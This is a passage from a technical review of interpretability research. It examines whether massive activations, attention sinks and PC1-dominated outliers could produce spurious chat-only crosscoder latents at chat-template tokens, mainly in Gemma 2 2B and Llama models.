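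| The same, but with only queries and keys normalized at the attention input | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalization | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Training loss only at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| A gate on each head that depends on the current activation | 6.4% | 186 |

DynamicTanh squashes each entry separately, so it cannot turn a few large entries into a near-constant vector. The model with DynamicTanh nevertheless had more sinks than the standard one. The models trained with a loss only at late positions had much larger massive activations and far fewer sinks. All seven models predicted text about equally well, with perplexities between 9.8 and 10.6. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations and attention sinks occur together because of the standard architecture and training recipe,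 and that neither is needed for good predictions.

This is consistent with the result from LLaMA3-8B. Removing massive activations from a network that learned to use them to make sinks also removes the sinks, but a network trained without massive activations can learn to make sinks another way.

Other experiments separate massive activations from attention sinks. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) traces massive activations to gradients that accumulate at a sink during training because many later tokens attend to it. A large activation dampens these gradients. Weakening the gradients that flow through the value vectors suppressed massive activations but largely preserved the sinks. In a small pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) replaced the plain running sum over layers with attention residuals. The average largest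 activation fell from 97.9 to 38.9, while the share of attention on sinks rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.202.

Results for gating, which lets a model scale down the output of its attention heads, are less consistent. In the pilot, a gate halved the largest values but had little effect on sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports that a gate reduced both in Pythia-410M. The design of the gate seems to matter. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues used one gate per token instead of one per head, the largest value still fell to 316, but the sink ratio stayed at 31.2%.

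*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) revises the view that massive activations are the main cause of sinks. It argues that both keep attention from mixing tokens too much, but in different ways. Sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens by drawing attention away from them, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the rest. In the paper's main intervention, removing the sink token's value vector brought the sinks back with massive activations fully suppressed. This fits the account, because a sink without a value vector has nothing to pass on to other tokens, so massive activations are not needed to limit mixing.

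A template token can therefore be a sink even if its norm is ordinary. If chat tuning turned end_of_turn into a sink without enlarging its activation, comparing norms would not reveal the change. This is plausible in Gemma 2 because, according to its technical report, the model normalizes the output of each block as well as the input. In the 7B experiment, the same arrangement reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520 but left the sinks almost unchanged. It does not prevent massive activations altogether, since Gemma 2 2B still has them at BOS.

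### The first principal component

One very long activation can dominate statistics computed over thousands of tokens. The first principal component, or PC1, is the direction along which activations vary most. If $\bar x$ is the mean activation, PC1 and its share of the total variance are

$$v_1 = \underset{\|v\|=1}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot (x - \bar x))^2\big], \qquad w_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_1 \cdot (x - \bar x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar x\|^2}$$

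Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a bound for the related case in which one does not subtract the mean. Let $M$ be the squared norm of the first token and $R$ the sum of the squared norms of all other tokens. Let $a$, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the other tokens align with the first. Then the top direction accounts for at least

$$\frac{M + aR}{M + R}$$

of the total squared length. The reason is that the top direction must capture at least as much as the direction of the first token, which captures all of $M$ and a fraction $a$ of $R$. If the first token is 100 times as long as each of 99 others, then $M = 10{,}000$ and $R = 99$ in units of an ordinary token's squared norm, and the share is at least 99%. Subtracting the mean makes little difference here, because one outlier among a hundred tokens moves the mean only a hundredth of the way towards itself.

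The bound depends on the norms and directions of the activation vectors, not on how many entries account for each norm. A dominant PC1 is therefore a sign of high-norm vectors that point in the same direction. It does not prove that those vectors contain massive activations, and it is not evidence of an attention sink.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured PC1's share of the variance at the middle layer of ten models. For some models, they recomputed it without certain tokens to find out where that variance comes from. The table gives the shares for texts of up to 128 tokens. The last column comes from separate runs in which the tokenizer did not add BOS, and a dash means they report no such run.

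| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens | No BOS added, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 98.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% | 8.8% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position cuts PC1's share from 97% to 3%, so nearly all of its dominance comes from that position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7%, so later tokens must also have activations with very large norms. Ignoring the first token would therefore work for Llama, but Qwen would need a different correction.

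When Llama is run without BOS, PC1's share is 98.2%, and it is still 91.3% after leaving out the first position. Omitting BOS therefore gives Llama outliers at later tokens that are not outliers when BOS is present.

### BOS and turn markers in Gemma 2 2B

Gemma 2 2B differs from the other models in the table. Excluding the first position lowers PC1's share only from 77% to 67%, but excluding special tokens as well lowers it to 15%. The second drop is unexpected because BOS, a special token, should already be excluded as the first token. Padding may explain it. The first filter removes position zero of the stored array, so if padding tokens precede a short text, its BOS is at a later position and isn't removed.

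The run without BOS confirms that the variance comes from BOS. PC1's share is 8.8% in that run and hardly changes when the first position is left out. Unlike in Llama, then, no other token takes over from BOS. This agrees with Owen and colleagues, who found massive activations in Gemma 2 2B only with BOS. Delisle and Tan took their activations from layer 13, the same layer number as the crosscoder study, which is a further reason to count BOS separately from the template tokens.

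But these measurements do not cover turn markers. Delisle and Tan ran the base model on Wikipedia paragraphs without a chat template, and BOS was the only special token they added apart from padding, which they excluded. The low share without BOS suggests that ordinary periods and commas are not strong outliers in Gemma 2 2B. It is not evidence about start_of_turn or end_of_turn, or about newlines and the words "user" and "model" at their positions in the template.

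Repeating the same exclusions on conversations would not settle the question either, because a filter for special tokens would probably remove the turn markers together with BOS, and any of them could then be responsible for a fall in PC1's share. A better test would remove only BOS and then record, for each template token in both the base and the chat model, its norm, its largest entry relative to the median, and the attention it receives from later tokens.

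## What chat tuning changes at template tokens

A crosscoder needs a chat-only latent only where the two models' activations differ. If the base and chat models have the same massive activation at the same token, one shared latent can reconstruct it in both, so the outlier cannot by itself create a chat-only latent, though it may still distort the dictionary's training. For outliers to explain the pattern directly, chat tuning must have changed them at template tokens. Sinks and massive activations mostly survive chat tuning in published comparisons, but almost all of these comparisons use ordinary text without turn markers.

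### How large the difference would have to be

Suppose both models have an outlier in the same direction at a turn marker, and the chat model's is $c$ times as long. One latent can reconstruct both if its chat decoder is $c$ times as long as its base decoder. Its relative norm difference is then

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{c - 1}{c}\right) = 1 - \frac{1}{2c}$$

An outlier that is 25% longer in the chat model than in the base model gives a score of 0.6, the upper end of the shared range. One that is twice as long gives 0.75, and the score reaches 0.9 only when the outlier is five times as long. Latent Scaling requires about the same difference, because this latent's error ratio is $1/c$, which is below 0.2 only if $c$ is above 5.

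A smaller difference is enough if the dictionary splits the outlier. A shared latent can reconstruct the part both models have, and a chat-only latent can add the excess. The chat-only latent then has an error ratio of 0 and a reconstruction ratio of $1/c$, so it counts as chat-specific once $c$ is above 2. As with Latent Decoupling, this split doesn't increase the L1 penalty, but BatchTopK discourages it.

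Chat tuning could also give a massive activation to a token that had none, such as a turn marker. The shared latent for the BOS outlier could not reconstruct it, because firing at the turn marker would add the outlier to the base reconstruction too, so the crosscoder would need a chat-only latent with almost the same direction. In their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found no chat-only latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any latent that scored below 0.6. This is evidence that chat tuning did not copy the BOS outlier to a turn marker, although several latents might reconstruct the outlier together, and then none of them would need a close chat-only match.

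Attention sinks affect the crosscoder differently because attention carries information from a sink to later tokens. A turn marker that becomes a sink therefore changes the activations of later tokens, not its own. In LLaMA2-7B, sinks add nearly the same vector to every later token. A latent that captures this change should fire throughout the reply, not mainly on template tokens. The marker's own activation must also have changed to explain latents that fire there.

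### Attention sinks before and after chat tuning

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, compared first-token sinks in four base models and their chat versions. The table gives the share of heads, across all layers, in which the first token is a sink at the threshold of 0.3:

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 88.34% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47% | 92.88% |
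| LLaMA2-13B | 91.69% | 90.94% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02% | 98.85% |

In the three LLaMA pairs, the shares differ by less than one percentage point. Mistral's share fell by about nine points, but the score doesn't show whether the attention moved to another token or spread over many.

Sinks also form early. Gu and colleagues trained a model with about 60 million parameters, and its first-token sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step pretraining run. A chat model therefore normally inherits its first-token sink from the base model.

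These scores cover only the first token of natural text. Gu and colleagues left sinks at periods and newlines for future work. Their score would work for turn markers, because it averages the attention a later token receives over only the tokens that can attend to it.

Two of their pretraining experiments suggest how chat tuning might move a sink. When they put the same token in the second or third position of every training text, the sink formed on that token instead of the first. When they left the first five tokens out of the training loss and treated them as a prefix, the sink could form on any of the five. Chat tuning resembles both conditions, because every Gemma conversation begins with the same four tokens and developers often compute the loss only on the model's replies. But the small models in these experiments were trained from scratch, on texts whose first token varied. Gemma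 already has a fixed first token, BOS, when chat tuning begins, so a sink is less likely to form elsewhere.

### Massive activations before and after chat tuning

Sun, Chen and colleagues also plotted massive activations in the chat versions of LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. Their values and positions were largely the same as in the base models, except that Mixtral's newline token lost its massive activations after tuning. Chat tuning can therefore change which delimiters have massive activations. However, a crosscoder would represent a loss like Mixtral's with a base-only latent, and the latents that need explaining in Gemma are chat-only.

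The part of the network that produces massive activations seems to change even less. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models in which each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of the 6,144 experts produce the massive activations, and removing all three eliminates these activations. The researchers found the same three in the base and post-trained versions. They also found the same experts before and after tuning in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has two, and Mixtral, which has one.

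This result does not settle the question for turn markers, because an unchanged mechanism can respond to different tokens. In Mixtral, the same expert produces the massive activations before and after chat tuning, but the newline has them only before tuning.

Massive activations can appear even on kinds of input that the base model never received. *See What You Are Told* (2025) examines LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images as well as text and was built from Vicuna, a chat model tuned from LLaMA2-7B. It reports that LLaVA's massive activations are in coordinates 1415 and 2533, the same two as in LLaMA2-7B, and that some image tokens also have them there. A new turn marker could become an outlier in the same way. Researchers could check for this by reading only the base model's few massive coordinates at each template token of the chat model.

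It may be harder for a turn marker to become an outlier in Gemma 2 2B than in Llama. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in nearly every model they tested, whatever token comes first develops massive activations. Gemma 2 2B is an exception. Owen and colleagues found that its massive activations appear only with BOS. The mechanism therefore seems to depend on BOS itself as well as on its position, so a turn marker would have to acquire whatever property of BOS triggers the mechanism.

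### Norms in the chat model

The only published observation about norms in this pair of models is that they are generally larger in the chat model, which shifts the relative norm differences to the right. Minder and colleagues do not report the size of the increase or give separate values for template tokens. The shift affects shared latents in general, many of which fire on ordinary words, so the increase is probably not confined to turn markers.

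A modest general increase in activation length could change which latents count as chat-only. If all chat activations were 10% longer, latents that both models use equally would score about 0.55 instead of 0.5. Correcting for this would raise the cut-off for chat-only latents only slightly, from 0.9 to about 0.91. But in Minder and colleagues' ranking of the 134 chat-only latents, the highest score is 0.953 and the 93rd is 0.907, so at least 42 would lose the label.

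Those 42 include latents 38009 (refusals) and 4622 (requests for detail), whose template shares of 0.902 and 0.907 are the highest of the 15 interpretable latents. Their reconstruction ratios of 0.06 and 0.08 would rise only to about 0.07 and 0.09, far below the limit of 0.5 for chat-specific latents. A general increase in norm could therefore change how many latents count as chat-only without explaining why these two directions are largely missing from the base model.

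Comparing activations directly, without a crosscoder, reveals little about turn markers. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) compares six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with their chat versions on the same web text. In the median model, the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 at 17.1% of tokens in the middle layers, 13.0% in the early layers and 12.7% in the late layers. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a token whose activation kept its direction but became ten times as long would count as unchanged.

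Results from web text may also understate how much base and chat models differ on conversations. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the base and chat activations of Gemma 2 9B were similar at all depths on web text, but much less similar in the later layers on prompts that test instruction following. The comparison covers whole prompts, so it does not show how much of the difference lies at template tokens.

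The closest thing to a measurement at turn markers comes from *Breaking the Block* (2025), which trained SAEs on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and averaged each latent's strength at several template tokens over 1,000 samples. Llama puts the speaker's role between a marker that opens the header and one that closes it. At the opening marker, the strongest latent averaged 7.12 and the second strongest 0.80. No latent averaged more than 1.19 at the closing marker, 0.81 at "user" or 0.50 at "assistant". The strongest latent at the opening marker could reflect a massive activation, but it could equally be an ordinary latent that identifies the token. There is no matching figure for the base model.

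Reviewing earlier research, Minder and colleagues describe role markers as focal points of attention and mention studies in which instruction tuning reshapes attention. But later tokens may attend to a marker because it holds useful information about the conversation, in which case the marker would not be a sink.

None of these studies measured norms, massive activations or sink scores at turn markers in both a base model and its chat version. A search for such measurements in Gemma, Llama and Qwen found none.

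### Markers that the base model never learned

A difference at turn markers could also arise because the markers were rare or absent in the base model's training data. Developers often reserve special tokens in the vocabulary so they can fine-tune the model later without changing its tokenizer. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed methods for detecting under-trained tokens and found untrained special tokens in many models.

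Some models, including Llama 3 8B, use separate embeddings for reading tokens and for predicting them. In these models, a token's reading embedding changes only when the token appears in the input, apart from weight decay, which slowly shrinks weights during training. The embedding of an unseen token therefore stays near its starting value, which is usually small, or shrinks towards zero. Normalization before the first attention block then scales it up to normal length, even though training never gave its direction a meaning.

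The first Gemma models use the same embeddings for input and output. Every training step therefore also changes the embeddings of tokens absent from the training data, because the model learns not to predict them. Land and Bartolo explain that these embeddings all move away from the model's average output and come to share a direction. If Gemma 2's base model was never trained on start_of_turn and end_of_turn, their embeddings should resemble each other and those of tokens known to be unused. Researchers could check this from the model's weights alone.

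A special token may have been trained even if pretraining had no official use for it. Land and Bartolo often found signs that models had seen tokens such as the mask marker. They suspect that these tokens appeared as ordinary text in code and in guides about language models. Chat markers could reach a base model in the same way, if its tokenizer accepts them in plain text.

*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) documents a case of chat markers that were certainly untrained. The developers gave the markers random embeddings before pretraining and left them unchanged until mid-training, a later stage that introduced conversations. This did not destabilize the smaller model, XS.2, but in the larger M.1, the mismatch between the markers and ordinary tokens caused sudden jumps in the gradients and made training unstable. A crosscoder comparing M.1 before and after mid-training would probably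 find large differences at the markers, partly because the earlier model had never learned them.

The developers then set each marker's embedding to the average of its word pieces' embeddings and trained only the embeddings and the output layer for 100 steps. A similar short training run could serve as a control for model diffing, since it would introduce the markers to a base model without changing how its layers process a conversation. Latents that then disappeared from the chat-only group would have been there because the base model was unfamiliar with the markers.

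Untrained embeddings can also lead to the other mechanical cause. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace outliers at periods and newlines partly to their embeddings, which align with the learned normalization scales and so are unusually large after normalization. Chat tuning could give a turn marker such an embedding. This is more likely in Llama, where some template embeddings differ greatly between the base and chat models, than in Gemma, where Minder and colleagues did not see this difference.

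Qwen could help separate the two causes. When Galichin and colleagues applied SAEs trained on base models to chat models and chat text, the reconstructions became worse in Gemma and Llama but hardly changed in Qwen2.5. They attribute Qwen's result to the large amount of conversation data in its base training. If a crosscoder for Qwen2.5 still had many chat-only latents at template tokens, unfamiliar markers would be a poor explanation, but outliers could still be the cause because Qwen-2.5-7B has activations with very large norms beyond the first token.

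### The token substitution in Llama

Minder and colleagues replaced Llama's three markers with plain text. A double newline replaced the marker that opens a header, and four hash signs replaced both the marker that closes the header and the one that ends a turn. The words "user" and "assistant" stayed the same.

The substitution removes the difference between the two models' marker embeddings. Newlines and hash signs are common in web pages and code, so the base model has learned to process them. If a chat-only latent fires on one of these substitutes, the cause can't be a marker missing from the base model's training data. The whole arrangement may still be rare in that data, because few web pages alternate between "user" and "assistant" this way.

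The change puts the chat model at a disadvantage instead, because it was tuned on the original markers. If it normally stores information about a request at the marker that ends the turn, it may store less at a row of hash signs, and the crosscoder would then miss latents that matter in normal use. The substitution also gives two markers with different functions the same string, so the model has to tell them apart by context.

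The substitution also doesn't control for outliers. The first newline can have massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, so replacing a marker with a double newline might introduce an outlier. A shared latent can reconstruct that outlier if it is the same in both models, but nobody has reported norms at these substitutes for either Llama model.

Minder and colleagues report no Llama crosscoder with the original markers, so we cannot tell from their counts of 97 and 17 chat-only latents how many the substitution removed. They report template shares only for Gemma, so we also do not know whether chat-only latents in Llama concentrate on template positions once the unfamiliar markers are replaced.

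Calculating the Llama share would also require a different definition of a template token. A row of hash signs can be a heading in a web page, and a double newline can end any paragraph, so the count would have to include these strings only where they replace a marker.

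## How high-norm tokens can distort a shared dictionary

A massive activation shared by both models can be represented without a chat-only latent, but it can still affect the rest of the dictionary. Tokens with high-norm activations have more weight in the training loss, in the choice of active latents and in Latent Scaling. They can also occupy dozens of latents that change from one training run to the next. This may explain the pattern in Gemma if chat tuning gave any template token a massive activation, but no published study has measured whether it did.

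### Weight in the training loss

Consider a batch of 100 tokens, 99 with activations of norm 100 and one with norm 3,000. If the dictionary makes the same relative error on every token, the long token's share of the loss depends on whether the loss squares the length of the error:

| | Squared norm | Unsquared norm |
|---|---|---|
| 99 ordinary tokens together | 990,000 | 9,900 |
| One long token | 9,000,000 | 3,000 |
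| Long token's share | 90.1% | 23.3% |

With squared error, the high-norm token counts nine times as much as all the other tokens together. If the error isn't squared, it counts as much as 30 ordinary tokens.

Lindsey and colleagues square the error in their crosscoder loss, while Minder and colleagues write the loss for both of their crosscoders with the unsquared length of the error. If Minder and colleagues' training code matches the formula, a single outlier affected their dictionaries much less than the 90% figure suggests.

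It would still have had some extra influence, because training changes each decoder direction in proportion to the latent's strength. For one model, let $\varepsilon$ be the error on a token and $f_j$ the strength of latent $j$. The gradients for the decoder direction $d_j$ are

$$\frac{\partial \|\varepsilon\|^2}{\partial d_j} = -2 f_j\, \varepsilon, \qquad \frac{\partial \|\varepsilon\|}{\partial d_j} = -f_j\, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\varepsilon\|}$$

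If a token's activation vector has 30 times the norm of an ordinary token's, its feature activations are about 30 times as large. At the same relative error, its reconstruction error is also 30 times as large. The token therefore affects the decoder direction about 900 times as much as an ordinary token if the loss squares the error, and about 30 times as much if it doesn't.

These figures describe the start of training better than the end. Massive activations are nearly constant, so a dictionary can learn to reconstruct them very accurately, after which they add little to the loss. Delisle and Tan measured the remaining squared error outside PC1 in trained SAEs. In GPT-2, large-norm tokens made up 1.4% of tokens and, by their figures, contributed about 0.6% of this error. In Pythia-1.4B they made up 2.9% of tokens and contributed about 1.2%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B they made up 1.9% of tokens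 and contributed about 26%.

### Which latents become active

BatchTopK ranks latents by strength across a whole batch, which gives high-norm tokens a second advantage. Apart from a constant, a latent's strength is the dot product of its encoder weights and the activation, so it grows with the activation's norm. For example, with one model and encoder weights of length 1, a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to a token of norm 100 has a strength of 50. A latent with a similarity of 0.02 to a token of norm 3,000 has a strength of 60, so it ranks higher. Yet a similarity of about 0.02 is typical of random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions.

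The fixed threshold that replaces the ranking after training has the same effect. At a threshold of 40, a latent needs a similarity of 0.4 to fire on the ordinary token but only 0.013 to fire on the high-norm token. If encoder directions were random, about a quarter of the latents would fire on the high-norm token.

Training can keep a high-norm activation from taking up many places in a batch if the activation always points the same way, because encoder weights perpendicular to that direction don't respond to it. This may be why Bussmann and colleagues found very few active latents at GPT-2's BOS token. An outlier's norm alone therefore doesn't determine how many places it takes up.

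Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, tested the effect of the dot product on SAEs for Qwen3-8B. They replaced it with a score proportional to

$$\|x\|^a \cos(x, w_j)$$

where $x$ is the activation, after subtracting a fixed offset, and $w_j$ the encoder direction. With $a = 1$ this is the usual dot product, and with $a = 0$ the norm has no effect. When training could choose one value of $a$ for the whole dictionary, it settled at about 0.26.

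The two kinds of dictionary reconstructed activations about equally well, but they contained different latents. Standard-dictionary latents with no counterpart in the new dictionary fired 22 times as much on the quarter of tokens with the highest norms as on the quarter with the lowest. For new-dictionary latents with no counterpart in the standard one, the factor was 4.7. The best single latent also identified labeled concepts with an average accuracy of 0.81 in the new dictionary, compared with 0.67 in the standard one.

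Naihin and Stambler then kept the dot product and reweighted the loss so that long and short tokens had equal gradients. This barely narrowed the gap in accuracy, so how their SAEs selected latents mattered much more than how the loss was weighted. If crosscoders behave similarly, using an unsquared loss would remove only a small part of the distortion. The advantage also appeared in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, and in SAEs that give every token the same number of latents, so competition across a batch is not the whole cause. But a quarter of all tokens is far more than the few with massive activations, and none of these dictionaries was used to compare two models.

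### How strong activations dominate Latent Scaling

Latent Scaling weights each token by the square of the latent's activation on it, regardless of the training loss, so a few strong activations can determine whether the latent counts as chat-specific.

A latent might fire with strength 10 on 900 ordinary tokens and with strength 300 on 10 turn markers. The turn markers would then make up 1.1% of its activations but 91% of the sum of its squared activations (900,000 out of 990,000). Suppose the latent's direction is equally strong in both models on the ordinary tokens, but absent from the base model at the turn markers. If no other latent reconstructs that direction, both scaling ratios are 90,000/990,000, or about 0.09, so the latent passes the test for chat-specific latents. With a squared training loss, its best base decoder is also 0.09 times as long as its chat decoder, which gives a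 relative norm difference of about 0.95.

This latent would count as chat-specific even though 99% of its activations reflect something the models share. Its template share would be about 1%, so it would not be among the roughly 54 latents that fire mostly on template tokens. An outlier at turn markers could therefore affect more chat-only latents than the 40% figure includes. Computing the ratios separately for template tokens and other tokens would reveal such cases.

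### Amplified and relocated outliers

For a single latent that reconstructs an outlier in both models to count as chat-only, the outlier's norm must be at least five times as large in the chat model, which would be an unusual change.

This limit assumes that the outlier occurs at the same tokens in both models. Chat tuning could instead give a turn marker the role of an attention sink and, with it, a massive activation like the one at BOS. The sizes along the outlier direction might then be:

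| Token | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| BOS | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Turn marker | 0 | 3,000 |

A single latent cannot reconstruct this table exactly, because the ratio of its decoder lengths is the same at every token. The least-squares fit has a base decoder 0.62 times as long as the chat decoder, which gives a relative norm difference of 0.69. This fit leaves about 13% of the squared length unexplained.

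Two latents can reconstruct the table exactly. One fires at BOS and has base and chat decoders of equal norm. The other fires at the turn marker and has only a chat decoder. Each token still needs just one active latent, so BatchTopK does not favor the compromise. The turn-marker latent has a relative norm difference of 1 and scaling ratios of 0, so it passes every test for a chat-specific latent, even though it fires with the same strength whatever the user writes.

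This latent would also probably emerge early in training. Leaving it out would add 9 million to a squared loss at every turn marker, which is 900 times the squared norm of an ordinary activation in the example. Even with an unsquared loss, the error would be 30 times the norm of an ordinary activation. A latent for a rare kind of request would reduce the loss far less.

If BOS lost its massive activation when the turn marker gained one, the dictionary would need a base-only latent for BOS and a chat-only latent for the turn marker, and both would have the same direction. The BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B has only five base-only latents, and no chat-only latent closely matches any of them. A complete move of the massive activation from BOS to the turn marker therefore seems as unlikely as the simple copy in the table. This inference assumes that one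 latent reconstructs each outlier, which SAE experiments show is often false.

### Many latents for one direction

Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each of ten models, using different random starting values for each run. Each SAE used up to 64 active latents per token. To rank the latents by importance, they set each one to zero in the SAE's output and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They counted a latent as recurring if another run contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

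In GPT-2, the most important latents were less likely than random ones to recur in another run, although one might expect the model and its data to determine them most strongly. An average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models gave similar results. In all of these models, the first principal component accounts for more than 90% of the variance in the middle layer.

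The instability arises because a dictionary can reconstruct PC1 in many equally good ways. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. A component of size $a$ along $v$ needs only one latent that points along $v$, but two latents that lean to opposite sides can also reconstruct it exactly:

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u, \qquad a v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-)$$

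The parts along $u$ cancel. Since $u$ and $\theta$ can vary freely, there are infinitely many exact solutions, and different training runs reach different ones. TopK and BatchTopK limit how many latents are active but do not penalize how strongly they activate, so they do not favor any of these solutions as long as enough latents are available. Delisle and Tan call the partly aligned latents "tiles".

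Tiles can look extremely important when ablated. If the outlier has size 3,000 and the angle $\theta$ is 80 degrees, each of the two latents must have a strength of about 8,600. Setting one to zero leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, and the resulting error is nearly three times as long as the outlier. Most of that error comes from breaking the cancellation rather than from losing a concept.

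Several experiments support this account. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent that is perpendicular to PC1, they reproduced 88–100% of the average damage in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models. In another GPT-2 experiment, ignoring prediction errors at the first position raised top-50 recurrence from 5.5% to 70% without retraining, so most of the unstable latents had ranked highly because of the token with the massive activation.

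Recurrence also depends on how the researchers remove a latent. When they replaced its strength with another positive value from the same latent instead of zero, top-50 recurrence in GPT-2 rose to 83%. A tile that fires at nearly constant strength would change little under this replacement, so the cancellation would remain. But recurrence in Pythia-1.4B was still only 27.5%, so setting latents to zero does not explain all of the instability.

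Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its working latents. In GPT-2, the median number of tiles was 35 with 32 active latents per token, 65 with 64, and about 70 with 128. Doubling the dictionary size left the median at 64. On large-norm tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1, leaving about one for everything else the token represents.

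A crosscoder could therefore need dozens of latents, or tiles, for a single outlier. If a turn marker had a massive activation only in the chat model, its tiles would have little use in the base model, and many could count as chat-only. In Gemma, roughly 54 chat-only latents fire mostly on template tokens. That number is within the range of tile counts per model, but this is not evidence that the latents are tiles. The search for chat-only latents that duplicate a BOS latent could also miss tiles, because two tiles for the same direction can have a cosine similarity far below 0.9.

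The same outlier could also hide real concepts at a turn marker by using up nearly all the latents active at that token. BatchTopK leaves more latents for these concepts than TopK does because it does not fix the number of active latents per token.

Tiles should fire together, at nearly constant strengths, on the same few tokens. The interpretable latents that Minder and colleagues describe respond to different requests, so they do not match this pattern well. The remaining template latents may match it better. Researchers could check how often those latents fire together, how closely their chat decoders align with PC1, and whether they recur when the crosscoder is retrained.

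### How the sparsity method affects recurrence

A penalty on strength discourages tiles because the two latents in the formula have a total strength of $a/\cos\theta$, which at 80 degrees is 5.8 times what one fully aligned latent would need. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to their GPT-2 SAEs, top-50 recurrence rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active latents and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. SAEs trained with only an L1 penalty reached 100% in GPT-2, compared with 17.5% for BatchTopK.

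This creates a trade-off for crosscoders, because BatchTopK avoids most of the false chat-only latents that the L1 penalty produces but does not discourage tiles. Better results on Latent Scaling therefore do not show that a BatchTopK dictionary would find the same latents again.

Recurrence across runs also doesn't prove that a latent represents a concept. At the penalty strength that brought recurrence to 94.9%, the number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from about 65 to about 1,300 per run, and most of them recurred. The penalty made the latents reproducible but did not concentrate PC1 in one of them. An L1 crosscoder could therefore find the same template latents in every run even if an outlier had produced them.

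### Overall fit and PC1 removal

A dictionary with a good overall fit can still reconstruct most of the activation poorly. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\, \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\, \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

If the dictionary reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the fraction of variance it leaves unexplained outside PC1 is about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times the fraction it leaves unexplained overall, where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the total variance. Delisle and Tan found that this approximation was accurate to within 0.2%. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

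Minder and colleagues report that the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma explains 87.6% of the variance on validation text. The fraction explained could be lower outside the first principal component (PC1). If PC1 held half of the variance and the crosscoder reconstructed it perfectly, the 12.4% left unexplained would be about 25% of the variance in the other components.

PC1 removal, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, keeps this direction out of the dictionary. They first compute the mean activation $\mu$ and the unit vector $v_1$ along PC1 from training data. The SAE receives

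$$x' = (x - \mu) - v_1\big(v_1 \cdot (x - \mu)\big)$$

and learns to reconstruct $x'$. Afterwards, the removed part goes back into the output:

$$\hat x = \mu + \hat x' + v_1\big(v_1 \cdot (x - \mu)\big)$$

The language model therefore still receives the PC1 component that its attention sinks may depend on, which requires one extra number per token. In the models where the most important latents had recurred less than average, top-50 recurrence rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

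### The smaller effect in Gemma 2 2B

Gemma 2 2B was one of the least affected models. Its top 50 latents recurred at a rate of 87%, compared with 58% for the whole dictionary, and removing PC1 raised the top-50 rate only to 93.5%. With BatchTopK, the method used for the crosscoder, top-50 recurrence was 72.5% in one set of runs and 78.7% in another, both above the average of about 60% for their dictionaries.

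The SAE contained two latents closely aligned with PC1, and these recurred in every run. PC1 accounts for about 78% of the variance in these Gemma activations, mostly because of BOS, so the overall unexplained variance understates the error outside PC1. The SAEs left 4.7% of the total variance unexplained but 20.8% of the variance outside PC1.

Given these results, the BOS outlier probably doesn't make Gemma's dictionaries unstable in general. The search for copies of a BOS latent is also somewhat more informative, because Gemma does have nearly aligned latents. But Delisle and Tan use "closely aligned" for a squared cosine of at least 0.6, and two latents that each just meet this standard relative to the same direction can have a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with each other. A search with a cut-off of 0.9 could therefore still miss a copy.

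The Gemma SAEs also used only the base model and Wikipedia text. None of these activations would have included a second outlier, at turn markers in the chat model.

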